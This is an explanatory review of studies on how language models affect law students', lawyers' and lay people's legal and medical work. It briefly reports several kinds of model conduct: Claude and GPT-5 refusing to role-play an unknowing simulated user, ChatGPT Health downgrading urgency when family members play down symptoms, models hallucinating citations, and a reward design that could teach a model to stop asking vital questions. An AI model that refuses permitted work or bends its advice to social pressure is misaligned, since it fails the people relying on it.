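Legal questions often have more than one defensible answer, so researchers usually have graders score legal work instead of checking it against a known result. In three trials at US law schools, graders scored work that students did with and without a model. In another study, practising lawyers answered research questions without AI, and graders scored their answers alongside those of four AI products. None of these studies compared people using a model with the model alone.

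### Faster with GPT-4, but hardly better

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how a language model affects people's legal work. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School each completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's job, some with GPT-4 and some without. They first watched about two hours of training videos, which taught them to split an analysis into parts and give the model the relevant rules. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

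| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4.0 scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

A B+ and an A− differ by about 0.3 on this scale, so even the largest gain was less than one grade step. The client memo benefited least in both quality and time.

Where GPT-4 improved quality, weaker students gained most. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an earlier study of law exams, found something similar. On those exams, GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and the best students gained nothing or did slightly worse.

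Before seeing their grades, the students in the 2023 trial correctly guessed which tasks GPT-4 had helped with most. That is useful for deciding when to use a model, but it doesn't show that they could recognise a particular wrong answer. Twenty-two people dropped out and were replaced, so the students who finished may have been unusually committed.

Choi and colleagues consider their results a lower limit on how much AI can speed up legal work, because they expected lawyers to get more practice, specialised tools and better models. The next trial tested specialised tools and better models.

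### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer tools. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had no legal database, while the 2024 version of Vincent AI, a legal research tool, used retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers first released the results as a working paper in March 2025.

*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) describes a study of 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota. Each student completed six tasks, two with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, in a random arrangement. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

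With AI, students produced considerably better work on four of the six tasks. Both tools improved clarity, organisation and professionalism, and o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. The gains were mostly in litigation work and did not extend to drafting a contract, the task GPT-4 had improved most in the 2023 trial. The two trials used different assignments as well as different models, so neither result shows that AI is good or bad at contracts in general.

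Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. The measure combines quality and speed, so someone who does equally good work in half the time is 100% more productive.

Students using Vincent had about as many hallucinations (invented material) in their work as students without AI, while those using o1-preview had more. Vincent's overall effect on accuracy was mixed, so avoiding invented material did not reliably make the work correct.

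Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining legal retrieval with a reasoning model could improve work further. This is plausible because the two tools had different strengths, but the trial did not test a combination. Many current research products combine the two, so the trial's results may not describe those products well.

J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, told Needham that "by and large you're not any worse off using AI as a tool." This may be true of average grades, but a rare, serious error can have little effect on an average. If the lawyer in the invented deposit dispute filed a clear, well-organised memo that relied on a nonexistent case, her client would be worse off than with a clumsy memo that relied on real cases.

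Schwarcz argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. His trial makes that comparison but does not test the model alone, so it cannot show how much the participants' corrections added.

### Reading with a model, then reasoning without it

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, April 2026) tests whether a model can improve a lawyer's immediate work while leaving her with a weaker understanding of the law. About 100 second- and third-year law students at Minnesota took part in autumn 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked on an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands.

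Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four stages.

| Stage | Time limit | Early-AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: summarise the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Comprehension: answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
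| Application: write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revision: improve the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

The researchers told the early-AI group to upload the sources and have Gemini summarise the rule. The students then had to read the sources themselves, check the summary and ask follow-up questions. This task is close to correcting a model's research, but the published accounts don't report how many errors the students found.

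The early-AI group's syntheses took less time and were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. After losing access to Gemini, these students also wrote better application memos than the control group, though the researchers had expected them to do worse.

Schwarcz explains the result in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* He says that Gemini helped students understand the rules, which then helped them apply the rules. When the researchers accounted for how well each student had done on the synthesis, the early-AI group's later advantage disappeared.

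That fits his explanation, but a simpler one is that the early-AI group's advantage may have come partly from better notes rather than better understanding. Students could consult their synthesis memos while writing the application memo, so the early-AI group still had a document that Gemini had helped write. The comprehension questions are a fairer test of what students had learned, because students had to answer them without the sources or AI. The researchers report that early AI use did no harm on these questions, which is reassuring but less impressive than the result for the memos. There were also only six questions, which is too few to measure understanding precisely.

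A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) also objected that the control group hadn't had enough time to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages, that the team had tested the time limit in advance, and that the control group used 69.46 of the 75 minutes on average. That average doesn't show whether the students had enough time, because they might have used nearly all of it either way. The researchers also don't know how students divided their time between reading and writing. If time was short, the trial shows that AI helps lawyers who are in a hurry, as many are, but not that it improves on careful reading.

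Another commenter suggested that the result may hold for work with a set framework, such as applying a known test to new facts, but not for work where a lawyer has to devise her own approach, such as advising a distressed client on strategy.

### Revising with the model at the end

In the last stage, everyone used Gemini to revise the application memo. Students with weaker memos generally improved them, but many with stronger memos made them slightly worse. The students' ranking stayed much the same, but the differences between them shrank.

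Schwarcz suspects that the students were tired after nearly three hours and accepted too many of Gemini's changes. He says that a model can make a writer's words subtly less precise, and that the writer may not notice because she already knows what she meant. Suppose a tenant's lawyer writes that the landlord may deduct "only the reasonable cost" of repairs, and the model shortens this to "the cost". The sentence reads better, but it no longer says that the cost must be reasonable, which is part of her client's case.

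Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation, and the trial's design makes it difficult to test. No students revised their memos without Gemini, so the trial can't show whether tired students working alone would have done better. Chance could also produce some of the pattern. Memos with unusually high grades may have been a little lucky and would tend to score lower when graded again, while those with unusually low grades would tend to score higher.

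The trial gives some support for lawyers using a model early, on a narrow task with sources they have already chosen, and checking its summary against those sources. Students who had Gemini from the start also produced better final work than those who had it only for the revision. In medicine, physicians who saw the model's answer first did at least as well as those who saw it second.

But the early and late uses involved different tasks and very different amounts of time, so timing alone may not explain the results. The researchers also supplied the five sources themselves, avoiding commercial research tools because those would have given each student different material. The trial therefore doesn't show what happens when a model's early search misses the controlling case, which is one of the main dangers of using a model at the start.

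In the deposit dispute, the lawyer could give the model both versions of the statute and the relevant cases, check its account of the rule, and then apply the rule to her client's facts herself. After writing her memo, she could ask the model to list weaknesses in it instead of rewriting it. This would keep the wording under her control, although the Minnesota trial did not test this use.

Schwarcz recommends dividing work into small pieces and not relying on AI when tired or short of time. He still bans AI in his first-year classes, because a three-hour experiment can't show whether years of using it would keep students from developing the skills to check it.

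### Students and practising lawyers

All three trials used students, and none had practising lawyers correct a model's research. Schwarcz says he would like to run such an experiment but hasn't been able to afford it, since he would probably need at least 100 lawyers for three hours each. He considers his students reasonable stand-ins for lawyers in their first or second year at a firm.

He predicts that senior lawyers would benefit more from AI than junior ones, because much of their job is already judging other people's drafts and asking for changes. But experienced lawyers also start from a higher level, so they may have less to gain, like the specialists in the Chinese study of rare blood diseases. Senior lawyers might still be better at catching serious errors, even if their average scores rose less.

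### Lawyers against research products

*VLAIR* (October 2025), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared practising lawyers with four AI products on 200 questions about US law. Six large law firms helped write the questions and supplied reference answers. The lawyers, all from one US firm, had two weeks to answer and could use any research tool that didn't involve generative AI.

Three of the products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, specialised in law, and the fourth was ChatGPT. Each received the questions in July 2025 without any follow-up. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authority 40%, and suitability for a colleague or client 10%.

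Scott, in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, gives the scores for each criterion.

| | Lawyers | Legal AI products (average) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| Authority | 68% | 76% | 70% |
| Suitability | 60% | 70% | 67% |

The lawyers' weighted score is $0.5 \times 71 + 0.4 \times 68 + 0.1 \times 60 = 68.7$, which rounds to the reported 69%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%. They answered within seconds or minutes, while Legal Tech Monitor reports that the lawyers took about 23 minutes per question.

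Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were fully correct. This grading method probably lowered the lawyers' scores. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, but their answers were shorter and more often left out something in the reference answer. Some of those answers might still have served a client well.

The lawyers outscored the AI products on four of the ten types of question. According to Vals AI, their advantage came from questions that required a deeper understanding of context, a complex review of several jurisdictions, or judgement in combining sources. Legal Tech Monitor's examples are distinguishing similar precedents and reconciling conflicting authorities. Both tasks resemble applying law to facts, which models also handled poorly on the Japanese bar exam.

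Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* reports that lawyers also did much better on surveys of the law in all 50 states, but the test included only one such question, which isn't enough to establish a general advantage. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source. The lawyers and ChatGPT gave correct and complete answers but cited too few authoritative sources. A product that searched each state in turn might do much better.

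Scores were 14 points lower on average for the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's score didn't drop. Results were also mixed when a question didn't make clear which sources to consult. Vals AI suggests that lawyers can supply this context themselves. They could also add it to a model's search plan.

The AI products together scored higher than the lawyers on 150 questions. Vals AI reports that the AI products led by an average of 31 points where they were ahead, and the lawyers by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. These margins and the overall scores can't all be simple averages over the same questions. If they were, the AI products' overall lead would be about 21 points ($0.75 \times 31 - 0.25 \times 9$), but it was between 5 and 9 points. The overall scores are therefore more reliable than the margins.

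The choice of products also limits the comparison. Companies could withdraw before publication, and vLex withdrew its product, Vincent. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which run two of the largest legal research services, didn't take part. Vals AI discloses that at least one participating company is its customer.

The test also gave lawyers fewer chances to help. The questions indicated which jurisdiction to search, and nobody could clarify a question or correct a first answer. One instruction named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the right law, although Vals AI left the question out of the scores. This is an encouraging sign that research products can catch a user's mistake, but it is only one example.

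The lawyers did better than the products on some types of question, which suggests that they could improve on a model's research. To test this, researchers would need to have lawyers correct the products' answers, then grade the corrected answers and compare them with the original answers and the lawyers' own.

### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers sometimes fail to correct a model's research. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported instances worldwide of legal practitioners using AI to prepare court submissions that contained invented citations, incorrect legal analysis or both. The count includes only errors that someone found and reported.

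Nobody knows how many submissions lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. A count of 370 would be 0.37% of 100,000 submissions but 0.0037% of 10 million. The true number of faulty submissions is also probably higher than the count, since judges and opposing lawyers don't check every citation. The count can rise because more lawyers use AI or because courts look harder for mistakes, even if each lawyer has become more careful.

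A controlled test can measure an error rate because the researchers know how many questions they asked. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering and found that tools including Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. These rates describe the tools' answers as they were in 2024, before any lawyer had checked them. The share of bad submissions depends on the lawyer as well:

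$\text{share of faulty submissions} = \text{share of faulty drafts} \times \text{share of those that the lawyer fails to fix}$

Suppose 20% of drafts contain a false citation and lawyers miss 5% of these. One submission in 100 will then be faulty. If a better tool cuts the 20% to 10%, but lawyers check less and miss 10% of the faulty drafts, one submission in 100 will still be faulty.

Even experienced lawyers don't always check a model's research. Midwest Frontier AI describes a US federal prosecutor with a 30-year career who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing. It also describes lawyers in New York and Iowa who lacked access to paid legal databases, used AI instead, and were then fined by courts. Lawyers need both time and sources to correct a model's research, and each of these lawyers was short of one.

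## Results with people who are not experts

In a large British trial, people with no medical training gained nothing from a model's suggestions, even though less experienced physicians had gained more from them than specialists did. A junior physician knows which symptoms to report and roughly what a sensible diagnosis looks like. Most patients don't, which limits what they can tell a model and what they can correct.

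### What a lay user lacks

Lay users often don't know which facts matter. The tenant in the invented deposit dispute would probably tell a model that his landlord kept the deposit to pay for repainting. He might not mention that he moved out in March 2024, because he has no reason to think the date is important. His lawyer would add the date before the search began.

People who are not experts also don't know what a good answer looks like. A tenant would find a memo that applied the wrong version of a statute as convincing as one that applied the right version. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4.0 answered health questions that lacked details, much as patients' questions might. Expert and non-expert judges both accepted only 31% of the 94 answers, and the two groups agreed on just 34%. The model is old, but the disagreement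 between the judges is a problem with any model.

People who are not experts also don't know which sources to rely on. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that lay people already found online health information fragmented, inconsistent and hard to evaluate. A chatbot combines this information into one coherent answer, which is easier to read but can hide disagreements between sources that would have made a reader cautious.

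### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people in the UK could use a model to assess a medical problem. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use any other source. Most of the control group used a search engine. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor.

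The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table combines their results with the control group figures reported in Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

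People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at identifying the condition. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the difference between chatbot users and people who used search tools was statistically significant (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

The models could nearly always name a relevant condition, so most of the loss in identifying conditions occurred in the conversation. But even when given the full scenario, they chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still often have done the wrong thing.

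The 94.9% figure also overstates what a real patient could get from these models, because the written scenarios, like the vignettes in the physician trials, already contained the relevant facts.

### Where the information was lost

According to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release about the trial, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that both users and chatbots made mistakes. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half the mistakes seemed to come from users, who left out important symptoms or gave too little detail. That estimate is rough if it comes from the same 30 conversations.

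One participant told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had not fully described how bad the pain was, where it was or how often it came. Those details would probably have led the model to gallstones, the correct answer. Mahdi says that people tend to give information a little at a time, and that partial or irrelevant details easily distract the models.

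Two other participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency room.

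The researchers give this as an example of small changes in wording producing very different advice. But the second participant also said that the headache was sudden, which the first had not mentioned. A doctor who heard the first description could have asked how the headache started. GPT-4o gave advice without asking, and the participant had no way of knowing that the question mattered.

Users also missed correct information in the models' answers. Bean and colleagues found that the models often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, which people struggled to tell apart, and that some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. An expert can keep the good parts of a mixed answer, but a lay user may have to accept or reject all of it.

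### Newer models

All three models were among the best available in late 2024 but are now old, and OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4o used in the trial. The company told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That figure comes from OpenAI's own data and doesn't show whether the models ask the right questions.

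The participants were also acting out made-up scenarios. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too ill or frightened to describe it well.

A trial with 2026 models and real lay users would show how much has changed. A larger study in China, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare a language model with an ordinary internet search. It ran from April to July 2025, so its results would also describe older models.

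Some newer evidence comes from tests without lay users. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice shifted were 11.7 times higher (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

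OpenAI replied, according to Advisory Board (2026), that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product, which is designed for follow-up questions that add context. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives this objection some support. It reports a partial replication with 17 scenarios and several newer models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant, and attributes some of the measured failures to the test's format. But OpenAI's objection also depends on users supplying the missing context, which many of the British participants didn't do.

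### Telling the model to ask first

Hua and colleagues studied the start of the conversation, when a patient has only a vague or misleading idea of the problem. In July 2026, they typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" into ChatGPT running GPT-5.5. It replied with a long list of home remedies and warning signs, followed by four questions, including one about major medical conditions. A patient with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection might need emergency care, but could easily stop reading before that question.

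The team then wrote four cases that opened with a harmless-sounding or incomplete message and revealed the danger later. They ran each case once on three models: OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one condition, the models received only the patient's messages. In the other, they also received an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, correct dangerous plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

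| What the model did | No instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan once the patient mentioned it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asked about long-term illness or medication after the first message about vomiting | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

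The instruction changed the order of the conversation and led to more questions from the models, but the last row shows that these did not reliably include the question that mattered.

In these runs, the patient's messages followed a fixed script, so the important facts came out whatever the model asked. The team therefore repeated two cases with Gemini playing the patient and answering only the questions it received. In the vomiting case, before the script made the patient mention the skipped insulin, diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the other case, a woman thought she had pulled a leg muscle but might have had a blood clot. The model uncovered the long car journey that raised her risk in all six runs.

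Once the patient mentioned the insulin, every model identified the danger and changed its advice. The models had the medical knowledge but lacked one fact that only the patient could supply. A lay user can make this kind of correction well if something prompts her to.

Hua and colleagues stress that four cases can't show how often models fail, and that the final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction. They also had no real patients, which matters because Bean and colleagues couldn't predict their participants' failures from conversations with simulated users.

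### Trust in legal evidence

People with and without legal training tested *LawCompass*, the legal research system described earlier, which ran mainly on DeepSeek-V4. Each participant completed three tasks and then evaluated the system.

| Average score out of 5 | Legally trained | Not legally trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Usefulness | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Trust in the evidence | 3.8 | 4.5 |
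| Clarity of search results | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Value of deep research reports | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.1 | 4.4 |

Lay users gave higher scores than legally trained users throughout, and the gap was largest for trust in the evidence. The legally trained users may have noticed weaknesses that the lay users missed. In a separate test, two annotators with legal backgrounds checked the top five passages the system found for each of 20 legal questions, and the system's precision was 79%. A lawyer might recognise the irrelevant passages more easily than a lay user, who might see only five citations with working links.

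But the scores can't establish this. *LawCompass* doesn't give the number of participants, and the averages came from rating their open-ended comments, so they depend on the raters' judgement as well as the participants'. The study also didn't test whether either group could tell good evidence from bad.

A trust rating measures how people feel about a system, not whether its answers are correct. Lay users who couldn't recognise a system's errors could give it a trust rating of 4.5 whether it was right 95% or 60% of the time. Showing users a model's reasoning can also raise their trust without making the model more accurate.

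The paper's sample report shows another difficulty. A user asks how much compensation he can get for being dismissed. The report gives the basic amount under Chinese law, called N, as his years of service multiplied by his monthly wage. He may be owed N, N plus one month's wage, or twice N, depending on the type of dismissal.

For someone who earned 10,000 yuan a month for four years, these come to 40,000, 50,000 and 80,000 yuan. The report's advice to identify the legal category of his dismissal first is sound, but it leaves him to do the hardest step without the legal knowledge it requires. The system could have asked what reason the employer gave and how much notice he received, then explained which category probably applied.

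### A tree of small decisions

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to help people direct a model on work that they couldn't specify or check themselves. The task was to write a requirements document for a website. Their system, published in February 2026, works as follows:

1. The user makes a general request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
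2. The model divides the project into a tree, with broad topics branching into specific decisions.
3. At each decision, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. She can also answer that she doesn't know or doesn't care.
4. It summarises her answers, adds them to a record of her preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit.
5. When no decisions remain, it writes the document.

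The team tested this on 37 projects based on real websites. For each one, they treated a description of the existing site as what the user wanted, and DeepSeek-R1 played a user without technical knowledge. The alignment score is the share of the site's requirements that another model judged to be in the new document.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Open conversation | Tree of decisions | Gain over conversation |
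|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% |

The paper's headline result, the best of the three, is a 54% relative gain for the tree over open conversation with Gemini. Open conversation was an unusually weak baseline, since it did worse than asking the user nothing. Compared with the coding tool, the tree improved Gemini's score by 19%. With Claude, the tree was only slightly better than either alternative.

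The team also built websites from some of the documents. A model judged that the tree raised the share of requirements met from 0.338 to 0.656. Human judges, who scored only the sites that worked, saw a much smaller rise, from 0.453 to 0.520.

Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten projects. The documents matched the requirements better as this person answered more questions, but the test didn't compare the system with open conversation. The simulated user was a reasonable stand-in on one measure, giving the same answer as people 67.7% of the time on questions where human annotators agreed. The team had to use DeepSeek-R1 because Claude and GPT-5 wouldn't play a user who doesn't know the answer or doesn't care. Simulated lay users in other studies may have the same problem, and a simulated patient who always has an answer is easier to help than a real one.

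### Whether the tree would work in law or medicine

In website design, the right answer is largely whatever the user wants, and she can often recognise it among several options even though she may not know how to describe it. But a patient's preferences don't determine whether she has a blood clot, and a tenant's preferences don't determine which statute applies.

Some of the method could still transfer. The table shows how the tenant might cope with five questions in a tree about his deposit.

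| Question | Could the tenant answer it? |
|---|---|
| When did you move out? | Yes, and he could check the date against his lease or emails. |
| What did the walls look like when you left? | Yes, although his account may be one-sided. |
| Would you accept part of the deposit to avoid going to court? | Yes, because this is his decision. |
| Which version of the statute applies? | No, but his moving date helps to determine it. |
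| Were the marks on the walls ordinary wear? | No, he can describe them but not classify them legally. |

A legal or medical version should therefore ask users about facts and preferences, and leave professional judgements to someone qualified to make them. It would also have to treat "don't know" differently. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a user who doesn't understand a question gets simpler ones with recommended options. The real user got three of these and answered "recommended" to two. That is a sensible way to choose a website's alert setting, but on a legal question the tenant would only be approving the model's own judgement.

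"Don't care" answers could cause a worse problem. The team also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, partly by rewarding it for drawing fewer of these answers. This worked for websites, but a patient who thinks she has food poisoning may see no point in a question about diabetes, and a medical system trained this way could learn to stop asking it.

The tree can also build on a mistake. If the first answer is that a sore leg is probably a pulled muscle, the later questions may all be about exercise and painkillers. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may amplify early misunderstandings, and say it isn't intended for safety-critical uses that require expert oversight.

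### Asking questions and waiting for corrections

A system that waits for corrections relies on the user to notice an error and know roughly what should replace it. Experts can often do both, although they also miss errors. A tenant can correct a wrong moving date in a legal memo, but he is unlikely to point out that a case it cites from a neighbouring state isn't binding.

A non-expert needs to know less when a system prompts him with questions, because he only has to know about his own life. The model then has to identify which facts matter, and the insulin case shows that a model can fail at this too. If it doesn't prompt the patient about her diabetes, she may assume it isn't relevant.

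People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google with 163 people in total. Participants valued being asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomised comparison, they rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than an ordinary one. As with *LawCompass*, these ratings don't show that people made better decisions.

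The two designs can work together. A model could ask for the facts first and then list in plain language the ones it relied on, so that the tenant could correct "moved out in August" without judging the legal argument. He would still need another way to catch legal errors.

One option is to take the conversation to an expert. In Hua and colleagues' test, the models wrote summaries for this purpose. One described, in a few lines, a patient with diabetes who had been vomiting since the previous night and had skipped her insulin. The team didn't check whether the summaries were complete or useful to a clinician. A tenant could take a similar list of dates and facts to a lawyer, who would have the moving date before she started her search.
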